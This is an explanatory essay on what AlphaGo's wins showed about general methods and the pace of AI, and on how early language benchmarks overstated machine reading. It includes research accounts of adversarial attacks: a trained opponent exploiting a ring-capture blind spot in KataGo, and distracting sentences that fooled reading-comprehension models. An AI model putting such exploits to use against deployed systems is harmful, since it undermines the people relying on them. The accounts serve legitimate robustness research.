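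These results answer part of Marcus's objection. He had cited AlphaGo Zero's use of the Go board's symmetry as an example of hidden human guidance, noting that DeepMind left this out for chess, where it would have hurt performance. But AlphaZero did not use symmetry for Go either, and it still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero still relied on tree search, the rules of each game and a network shaped to fit the board. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to show that a game-playing system could be "general *and* strong".

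Marcus wrote in 2018 that AlphaGo and its successors could not learn a game's rules. This was true of the family until 2020, when MuZero learned to plan without being told the rules, in Atari games as well as board games.

Self-play has also worked in games with hidden information. In 2026 a program called Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion at Stratego, by 15 games to 1 with 4 draws. Stratego players cannot see which enemy piece is which. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, but it also needed a second neural network to estimate the identities of the hidden pieces. The win strengthens the case for self-play, and the extra network fits Marcus's expectation that different kinds of games would need different machinery.

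### Uses outside games

Dean lists what DeepMind achieved when it took the approach out of games. MuZero's general method improved video compression at YouTube by about 4% and the allocation of memory on computer chips by about 4%. More specialised versions brought gains of 5–30%:

- AlphaChip arranges the components of computer chips.
- AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. In one special arithmetic, it found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49.
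- AlphaDev improves short routines for sorting and hashing data.
- AlphaProof proves competition problems in mathematics. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The claim that AlphaGo's method was general therefore held outside games. A 4% saving is modest but worthwhile at YouTube's scale. Chollet said in 2019 that he knew of no application outside board games. The published results on Dean's list all appeared later, so they make his remark out of date but don't show that it was wrong at the time.

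The list also supports the sceptics. For each problem on it, a computer can try a solution and score it automatically. It can compress a video and measure the file, run a sorting routine and time it, or check a proof with a program that accepts only valid steps. These problems resemble Go in exactly the respects Finn and Etzioni named. None of the uses Hassabis mentioned in early 2016, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling and personal assistants, is on Dean's list. Etzioni was too pessimistic when he said the technique was not broadly applicable, but the reason he gave was a correct guide to where it would be hard to apply.

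Each success also required a new round of design and training. The program that beat Lee Sedol was not itself used to compress video. In Brundage's terms, DeepMind had a fairly general way of building narrow systems.

### Does AlphaFold count?

Popular histories often trace AlphaFold, the program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, back to AlphaGo. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史*, wrote that DeepMind produced AlphaFold, which earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, by extending the logic of self-play from board games to science. Dean disagrees, writing that AlphaFold does not seem to inherit its ideas from AlphaGo, despite the name, and she says the same of AlphaCode and AlphaEvolve.

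Dean seems to be right. AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already determined by experiment, and it did not play against itself or search a tree of moves. Quanta Magazine had described a different possible approach in 2018. Volunteers were already folding proteins in an online game called Foldit, and a machine might train itself in a similar way by trying to beat its own best score. People who expected DeepMind to make progress on proteins were right, but AlphaFold did not use the approach Quanta described.

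The answer changes if "the method" means only deep neural networks that learn patterns people cannot write down. AlphaFold then counts as a success for the method, and so do the language models that now write stories and explanations. Nielsen wondered about both kinds of writing in 2016, as well as mathematical proofs, which AI systems now also produce. His broad claim has held up very well, but AlphaGo was only one piece of evidence for it, since neural networks were already succeeding with images and speech before the match.

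### What reasoning models owe to AlphaGo

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a reasoning model called R1. For an experimental version, DeepSeek gave a language model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct answers, without showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

This resembles the second stage of AlphaGo's training, in which a network that had first imitated people improved by trial and error. The DeepSeek team also tried Monte Carlo tree search, following AlphaGo, and reported that it did not work well. A text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and the team found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning. In May 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues came closer to self-play by having one language model invent programming problems and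 solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers.

Like AlphaGo, reasoning models learn from automatically scored attempts, but they do not necessarily use its kind of search. This way of learning is older than AlphaGo. Dean points out that DeepMind updated the policy network with REINFORCE, a basic method that dates from 1992. AlphaGo showed that such learning could achieve a great deal at large scale, and it probably encouraged later researchers to try it, but it is hard to say how much longer they would have taken otherwise. The breadth of reasoning models comes instead from the huge and varied body of human writing on which they first trained.

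### How far superhuman play extends

AlphaGo's successors are far stronger than any human player, but their skill at Go can still have gaps. From 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for such gaps in KataGo, a free program that learned by self-play with methods derived from AlphaZero's. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, which they kept fixed while the opponent learned from its wins and losses. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs.

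The attacking program won by leading KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then gradually surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked to some extent on other Go programs of the same type, so the weakness was probably not a quirk of KataGo.

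Self-play can fail to remove such a flaw because the opponent is a close copy of the program. Sutskever told Quanta Magazine that in self-play the opponent immediately uses anything you discover against you, so "you must always improve". But if neither copy detects that a ring of stones is in danger, neither learns to attack one, and the mistake can go unpunished for millions of games.

KataGo faced a test that no human champion has faced, an opponent that had practised at length against a frozen copy of it. Such an opponent might well find traps that work on people too, but a professional who had lost several games to the same trick would start to watch for it. "Superhuman" accurately described KataGo's results against people who tried to beat it by playing good Go, but was misleading about its results against someone who knew this weakness.

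The flaw was also hard to repair. In 2024 Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Extra training on handmade examples of the trap | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but the new attackers mostly won with other versions of the same trap. This suggests that the programs had learned to recognise particular examples of the trap but not the general rule that a surrounded ring can die.

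## What AlphaGo's early win said about the pace of AI

Experts had expected computers to need another ten years to beat a leading Go professional. When AlphaGo did it in 2016, many people concluded that general AI would probably also arrive sooner than experts thought. This version of the argument about pace works only if the win really was early and early success at Go is a sign of early success at other tasks.

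### Forecasts of computer Go

DeepMind helped publicise the ten-year figure. In January 2016 Silver and Hassabis wrote on Google's research blog that experts had predicted at least another decade before a computer could beat an elite professional, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* gave the same estimate. One of these experts was Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone and had spoken to Wired in 2014.

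Other people had been far more pessimistic. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the New York Times in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. He reasoned that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program in a few months. When the journalist George Johnson asked him about the prediction again for a 2016 column, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, Hut replied, "I was way off, clearly."

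But some forecasters had expected the win much sooner. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) gave several examples less than two weeks before the match with Lee Sedol. Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in the strength of Go programs. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, had given Brundage an upper limit on how long the win would take.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | When computers would beat the best players |
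|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | In a hundred years, maybe longer |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 |
| Coulom | 2014 | In about ten years |
| Bowling | 2015 | By 2020 at the latest |

Bowling's prediction was right, and Yamashita's was off by only a year or two. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts in general thought, so the claim that "experts" expected another decade rested on a few quotations.

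But Yamashita's success was partly luck. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists the rank of the program Zen on a Go server, where a higher dan number means a stronger player. Zen rose from 1-dan in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012. At that rate it would have reached 7-dan, about the top of the amateur scale, in mid-2013. An experimental version briefly reached that level only in January 2016, reportedly with the help of neural networks.

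In *Go-bot, go* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto had noticed the slowdown. They expected that adding a little knowledge of Go to random simulated games would "eventually" let programs match the best humans. The trend line gave nearly the right date because a new technique made up for the slowdown, which Yamashita had not foreseen.

### Allowing for hardware and effort

Brundage argued that AlphaGo's success looked more sudden than it was because DeepMind had used much greater resources than anyone had used for a Go program before. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and Facebook's program, the only rival he knew to use graphics processors, had 64. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, while one or two worked on Facebook's program. DeepMind also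 had a large collection of human games to train on, though Brundage had not checked what data its rivals used.

AlphaGo's strength depended heavily on hardware. The smallest version that DeepMind tested, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen. Adding hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000. On that scale, a player rated 800 points higher wins about 99 games in 100.

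Brundage also extended the relationship between hardware and rating in these figures to the longer thinking time of the coming match, and found that extra computing alone might bring AlphaGo close to Lee's level. He gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning, and it won.

AlphaGo probably won earlier than small teams would have, but perhaps no earlier than a large company could have if it tried. According to Brundage, game-AI experts had met about a year before and generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

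This adjustment does not remove all of the surprise. In a 2014 New Yorker article quoted in the forum thread *The Electronic Holy War*, Peter Norvig, a director at Google Research, imagined almost exactly this kind of project, with a company hiring a group of experts and using a hundred times more hardware than anyone had applied to Go. He said he did not know whether that would be enough.

If money and hardware explain much of AlphaGo's timing, its win supports the more limited conclusion that AI may also master other tasks early if someone spends heavily on them and they respond to spending as Go did.

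### A slow climb and a quick finish

Computers took at least 30 years to progress from beginner to champion level at Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and estimates that programs were better than beginners by 1987. She dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

Go programs made the last part of their progress, from club level to beating a champion, much faster than chess programs had. Zen was 1-dan, the level of a solid club player, in 2009, and AlphaGo beat Lee seven years later. A roughly comparable advance in chess took 18 years, from 1979, when the leading program passed a rating of 2000, to Deep Blue's win in 1997. In July 2014, less than two years before the match in Seoul, Schaeffer and colleagues still classed the best Go programs as strong amateurs.

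Brundage suggested that human players may occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill, which a program can cross quickly once it gets there. He saw the same pattern in Atari video games. Programs were near human level around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 their average score was about six times the human one. People who start paying attention when a program approaches the champion's level see a sudden leap and may overlook the decades of progress before it. A program that plays as well as a strong amateur may soon play better than anyone, but people can't infer from this how far programs have progressed on other tasks.

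### Did other tasks also fall early?

Forecasts about other tasks from the same period directly test the second premise. In 2016 Business Insider predicted that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted over a million within a year. Neither prediction came true (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*), so progress on driving was slower than forecast in the same years that progress on Go was faster.

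Brundage judged Go well in 2017, but his forecasts for AI as a whole that year were only slightly better than chance. Early in the year he published a set of forecasts with probabilities, which he scored in his *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). His Brier score was 0.22. This is the average squared difference between each probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. He had been 90% sure that no human would beat AlphaGo, and was right. He had also given a 70% chance to something "really impressive" in transfer learning, where a system uses what it learned on one task to do another, and a 60% chance to essentially solving speech recognition. Neither happened that year.

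In 1997, the New York Times journalist Johnson wrote that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". In 2016 he wrote that this no longer seemed so true, since AI was still far from the fluidity of the human mind. As with chess, AlphaGo's win was a good reason to change his mind, because a narrow program had done what he had thought required human-like intuition.

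### The first-step objection

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticized AI optimists for what he called the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, explains that calling an early success a first step assumes that there is a successful last step. Someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky, because there may be a serious obstacle that nobody has noticed. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. For Dreyfus, the obstacle that AI researchers kept overlooking was common sense.

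The objection is correct that progress on one task need not be progress towards general intelligence. But the monkey example assumes its conclusion, because everyone already knows that climbing trees does not lead to the moon, while people disagree about where progress in AI leads. Mitchell lists three systems that people had described as steps towards general intelligence: Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Deep Blue's search and Watson's question-answering design did not lead to general systems, while GPT-3's successors can do a very wide range of work. The objection applied equally to all three, so nobody could have used it to predict which would lead further.

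The best reply to doubts about what AlphaGo's win meant for the pace of AI is that it showed deep learning improving with more computing power and data, without stopping at human level, and that both were growing fast. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. That is about 18 doublings in five years, or one every three to four months. OpenAI cautioned against assuming that this growth would soon stop.

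The cause given in this reply could also work on other tasks. DeepMind's tests showed only that more hardware helped at Go, and Brundage warned that a general way of building narrow systems need not lead to a general system. Still, people who expected neural networks to keep improving as they grew were right about language models. Their reasoning was better than the argument from an early win, and it didn't depend on AlphaGo arriving ahead of schedule.

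### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, revived an older debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would go "foom", meaning that one system would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected progress to be more gradual and widely shared, because useful AI would need many components that different organisations developed and traded.

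In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. A single network had replaced AlphaGo's two and had become superhuman after three days of playing against itself. He added that one laboratory had pulled far ahead of the rest without needing a large market in specialised components. He also stressed the speed of the gain, although his original argument had mostly concerned systems that improve themselves.

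Hanson replied that one capable system built mainly around one simple tool was weak evidence about broadly capable systems. He said that to learn how complex a broadly capable AI has to be, people should look at the most broadly capable systems available.

Broader systems did arrive, and their designs were fairly simple. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. These language models combined a standard neural network design with a huge amount of computing and beat many specialised programs. This supports Yudkowsky's view on simplicity and is the kind of evidence Hanson had asked for.

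Events have so far been closer to Hanson's view on speed and concentration. DeepMind's lead in Go did not last, since the free program KataGo also became superhuman with similar methods. Language models have improved over years, with several companies competing closely, and no laboratory has left the others behind within weeks. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, concludes that Hanson probably did slightly better. AlphaGo Zero was a good guide to how simple a powerful learning system could be, but not to how suddenly general AI would arrive.

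### Reactions in South Korea and China

The match had an especially large audience in East Asia, where Go has great cultural prestige. The Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* quotes the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote that people believed the game gave its players "a Zen-like intellectual refinement and wisdom". The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) describes how the media seized on the idea of an AI that thought for itself. That idea was closer to the general-intelligence claim than to anything DeepMind had shown. The coverage put great pressure on Ke Jie, who had earlier criticised other players for deifying AI. Lee Sedol drew a more modest conclusion at the award ceremony in Seoul, saying the match had shown his own weaknesses but "not the weakness of humanity".

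Within days of the match, the South Korean government announced about 1 trillion won (roughly $860 million) for AI research over five years. In July 2017, two months after Ke lost to AlphaGo, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. National plans usually take longer than two months to prepare, so Ke's defeat is very unlikely to have been the main cause. The claim that AlphaGo's methods would work on many other problems gave both governments reason enough to invest without believing that general AI was near, because such methods would be valuable even if every system built with them were narrow.

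### What surveys of researchers show

There is little sign that researchers brought forward their forecasts of human-level AI after 2016, which they should have done if they had taken AlphaGo as strong evidence for the pace claim. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts when there would be an even chance of human-level AI, and the median answer was 2040. Mitchell reports that in surveys from 2016 and 2018, the median answers fell between 2040 and 2060. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they do not show that researchers became more pessimistic.

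Forecasts changed more clearly with language models. Respondents to a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues predicted an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey, which was run before ChatGPT came out. The 2047 date is still within the range of the 2016 and 2018 surveys.

### How people remember old forecasts

Sceptics of the pace claim often point out that AI experts have been too optimistic before. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many famous predictions to their sources and found that some give a distorted picture. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and another researcher said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Still, Minsky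 was an optimist, and had written in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation".

Herbert Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This defence seems only partly convincing, because Simon was discussing which jobs would be cheapest to leave to people, and he still said machines would be technically capable of all of them.

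Claude Shannon can seem optimistic or cautious about AI in 1961, depending on which quotation a writer picks. Mitchell quotes him as confidently expecting something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser quotes him from a panel discussion that year, saying that attempts to simulate thought had had only "qualified success" and that tasks such as translation might need a different type of computer.

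Surveys give a better idea of what experts thought as a group. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Most were more cautious than the field's famous optimists. Only 27% chose 20 years or less, while 32% chose 20 to 50 years and 42% chose more than 50.

Collections of published forecasts have a similar problem. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that over a third of the dated predictions in their collection placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in a later collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews. People who seldom wrote about dates hardly appear in such collections.

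The quotations about Go became famous in much the same way, although they erred in the opposite direction. Hut's estimate of a hundred years and Coulom's of ten made AlphaGo's win look astonishing, while few people repeated Bowling's estimate of five.

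## Human-level scores on early language tests

Kasparov and Lee Sedol were champions, so everyone knew how strong the programs' opponents were. Between 2018 and 2021, language programs beat a less familiar standard, the average score of online workers on a benchmark. Whether such a result means a program can read depends on what the test measures, how the workers got their score, and whether the program had already seen the answers.

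Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. A human baseline is the score a stated group of people got on a benchmark under stated conditions. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

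### SQuAD and its human baseline

In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human score on a reading test called SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. It consists of 107,785 questions that online workers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, give the example of a paragraph on rain that mentions water vapour falling "under gravity", where the question is what causes precipitation to fall and the answer is "gravity". Every answer is a string of words from the paragraph, so a program only has to find where it starts and ends. Of 192 questions they examined, 13.6% required combining information from several sentences.

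To compute the human baseline, the team collected at least three workers' answers to each test question. They treated the second answer as the human attempt and the others as correct answers. They then scored the attempt in two ways. Exact match gives credit only for an answer identical to a correct one, apart from punctuation and articles such as "the". F1 gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

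Precision is the share of the attempt's words that are in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that are in the attempt. Suppose one worker marks "monsoon trough" and another worker's answer, "movement of the monsoon trough", is treated as correct. Leaving out "the", the shorter answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/4, so its F1 is 0.67. Its exact match score is 0, although both workers plainly understood the paragraph.

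Most mismatches between workers were of this kind. On the first version of SQuAD, people scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. This human baseline also depended heavily on how researchers measured it. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7%, while the SQuAD paper had reported 90.5% on its development questions.

By 2018 the official human baseline for exact match was 82.304%. Alibaba's program beat it by 0.14 points and Microsoft's by 0.35, but both programs trailed people by more than two points on F1. Exact match probably favoured the programs, because they had trained on tens of thousands of examples showing where workers tend to start and end an answer. The workers had only brief instructions, a suggested pace of 24 seconds a question and pay of $9 an hour.

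### The headlines and the replies

CNN reported that computers were "getting better than humans at reading", and another headline said that robots now read better than people, "putting millions of jobs at risk". *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test* (Lee, 2018) placed the result in a series with AI victories in chess and Go. These reports treated a score on one test as a general ability to read.

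SQuAD's makers disagreed that human-level scores meant programs could read as well as people. Pranav Rajpurkar told The Verge that many of the programs matched patterns. His colleague Percy Liang gave the example of a question about when someone was born, where a program can detect the word "when" and search the passage for dates. Liang said that even elementary school reading tests were harder, since they include questions about why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise. The language researcher Yoav Goldberg said that SQuAD's makers had measured human performance to check the quality of their data, not to measure how well people can read.

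Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) rated CNN's claim false. It showed how an unclear question could lower the human score. When asked for the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". On the day the Fortune story appeared, Gary Marcus wrote in a tweet quoted by The Next Web that the test showed machines could highlight relevant passages in text.

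Highlighting passages is useful, and here the transfer claim was better supported than the headlines. Alibaba's own publication Alizila reported in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* that the company had already used the underlying technology for several years to answer customers' questions during its annual shopping festival. Rajpurkar also defended the result as news, arguing that before SQuAD nobody could have confidently said that computers would match people even on factual questions about Wikipedia.

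### How programs answered without reading

Liang had evidence for his doubts six months before the headlines. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang added one irrelevant sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs and checked whether programs still answered correctly.

One of their paragraphs is about quarterbacks who played in the Super Bowl at an advanced age. It mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game, and a program called BiDAF correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang built their distracting sentence in four steps:

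1. They changed the names and numbers in the question, so that Super Bowl XXXIII became Champ Bowl XXXIV and 38 became 37.
2. They chose a false answer of the same type as the true one, in this case the name Jeff Dean.
3. They combined the two into a statement.
4. Online workers corrected its grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

The result was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A reader can see that this concerns a different man, number and game, but BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean. It had apparently been selecting a name close to words that resembled those in the question. In the original paragraph, both that shortcut and careful reading led to Elway, so the ordinary test could not distinguish between them.

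Jia and Liang ran the experiment on 1,000 questions and 16 programs, and gave the altered paragraphs to people as well. The table shows average F1 scores:

| | Original paragraph | One added sentence, chosen at random | Most damaging of up to five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 programs | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The middle column gives the fairest comparison. People lost points in the last column partly because several groups answered each question and only the worst result counted, so one careless group could lower the score. When the researchers let a computer search for strings of words that didn't have to make sense, the four programs' average score fell to 6.7.

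Other tests had shortcuts that let a program answer many questions after reading only half of each. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large test of this kind, workers read a first sentence and wrote a second one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. Guessing gets about a third of the labels right, but the classifier got about 67% right on SNLI.

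It could do so because workers had used predictable wording. One worker contradicted a first sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was "not" taking money for them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the words "nobody", "no" and "never" also signal the contradiction label.

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen suspected that programs used a shortcut, assuming that one sentence implied another whenever it contained all of the other's words. Their test, HANS, includes pairs for which this assumption fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a language model that Google had released in October 2018, got 84% of an ordinary inference test right but fewer than 20% of the HANS pairs on which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Guessing would have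 got half of those pairs right.

Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found a similar problem the same year in a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. BERT's best score was 77%, three points below that of untrained people. But when only one of the two assumptions contained the word "not", it was the correct one 61% of the time. Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated, so that the other assumption became correct. Each assumption was now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone no longer helped predict the answer, and BERT's accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

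These experiments show why the scores were weak evidence that a program could read. A program that could not read was almost as likely to score well as one that could.

### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the Winograd schemas

SQuAD tested only one kind of task. In 2018 researchers at New York University and elsewhere released GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which averages scores on nine tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether two questions mean the same thing. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) observe in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that GLUE's makers described it in a way that suggested success on these tasks meant progress towards understanding language in general.

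At first, neural networks scored no higher than 69. Within six months, BERT scored 80.5, according to an article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Google had trained BERT to fill in missing words in a large body of text and then trained it further on each task.

Nangia and Bowman published a human baseline for GLUE in *Human vs. Muppet* in May 2019. They gave paid workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test items. The workers' average score was 87.1. By early July a program had reached 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

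The people and the programs had been trained very differently. On the question-matching task, BERT trained on 364,000 examples and had an F1 score of 72.1, while people scored 59.5. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, it scored 55.8. They also had trouble writing instructions that matched the answer key, which suggests that BERT had partly learned the key's quirks. Across GLUE, people's average lead over BERT was 6.6 points, and it grew to 10.2 on items where all five workers agreed.

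GLUE also contained a task on which programs had made no progress. It was based on the Winograd schemas, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense. A typical example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Since the two versions differ by only one word, counting which words usually occur together should not help much. People scored 95.9 on GLUE's version and BERT scored 65.1, no better than always giving the most common answer. Nangia and Bowman called such tasks a serious blind spot of neural networks. Within months, other researchers raised the machine score to 90.4 by generating extra training examples.

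Wang and colleagues had already prepared a harder benchmark, SuperGLUE, with eight tasks. They expected major progress on it to require substantial innovations, including ways to learn from fewer examples. The human baseline on SuperGLUE was 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 89.9 at the end of December 2020, and a combination of several DeBERTa models scored 90.3 a few days later.

He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, called this "an important milestone toward general AI", which is a version of the pace claim. They added that the model was nowhere near human-level understanding, because people can take on a new task with little or no demonstration. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) likewise cautioned that a higher average did not mean machines had passed people on every task. The scores by task bear this out:

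| SuperGLUE task | People | DeBERTa (combined) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| What a speaker is committed to | 97.4 | 96.7 | −0.7 |
| Choosing a cause or an effect | 100.0 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
| Questions that draw on several sentences | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| Filling a gap in a news summary | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| Whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
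| Whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| Winograd schemas | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| **Average** | **89.8** | **90.3** | **+0.5** |

People outscored DeBERTa on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's overall lead came from one task, in which the questions draw on several sentences. Without that task, people would have led by 93.1 to 92.3. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) includes two diagnostic tests that the official average leaves out, and with these DeBERTa reached between 98.5% and 98.9% of the human level, depending on the kind of average.

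The human scores were unreliable. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that people and programs usually answered different sets of questions. Workers answered 100 of the yes-or-no questions, about 3% of the test, and scored 89%. With a sample that size, the standard error is about 3 points, more than twice DeBERTa's lead on that task. Known pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, but the pay for the task that gave DeBERTa its lead was unknown.

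Some answer keys were also wrong. One question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the key lists "yes" as the correct answer, even though the passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. On a question like this, a program that has picked up an accidental pattern in the data may outscore a careful reader.

### Which weaknesses later models overcame

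The programs of 2018 could not read like people, despite claims that they could. But some critics also drew conclusions about how far off machine reading was, and these have held up less well.

Programs soon overcame several weaknesses. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced a second version of SQuAD with questions that the paragraph does not answer, so a program could no longer just pick the most likely phrase. A strong program scored 66.3 on F1, and people scored 89.5. Programs passed the human score in March 2019, according to Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I*. Wang and colleagues had expected the remaining gaps on the Winograd schemas and on textual inference to be difficult to close. By 2023 the top program on SuperGLUE scored 98.6 on the schemas and 96.0 on inference, where people scored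 93.6.

Models also improved on tests designed to block shortcuts, which matters because higher scores alone might reflect better shortcuts. McCoy and his colleagues found that adding examples like those in HANS to the training data removed most of the weakness. Larger models later did better on HANS even without the added examples. The shortcut therefore came largely from training data with few examples where it failed, not from a fixed limit of neural networks.

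Distraction was a more persistent problem. In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added one irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems, much as Jia and Liang had done to paragraphs. The accuracy of the language models they tested fell by up to 65%. Those models could do far more than BiDAF, so a system could have wide abilities and still be easily distracted. The result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

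In January 2018, AI experts told reporters that computers were not even close to reading with human fluency, according to Valley News. The Verge wrote that machines might take "decades and decades" to understand text fully, but noted that methods once derided as hacks had sometimes combined into something powerful. Within about five years, language models could answer the questions about motives and hypothetical events that Liang had called harder, and they were doing well on professional exams. People still dispute whether this amounts to full understanding, but progress on the tasks the critics named took much less time than "decades" suggests.

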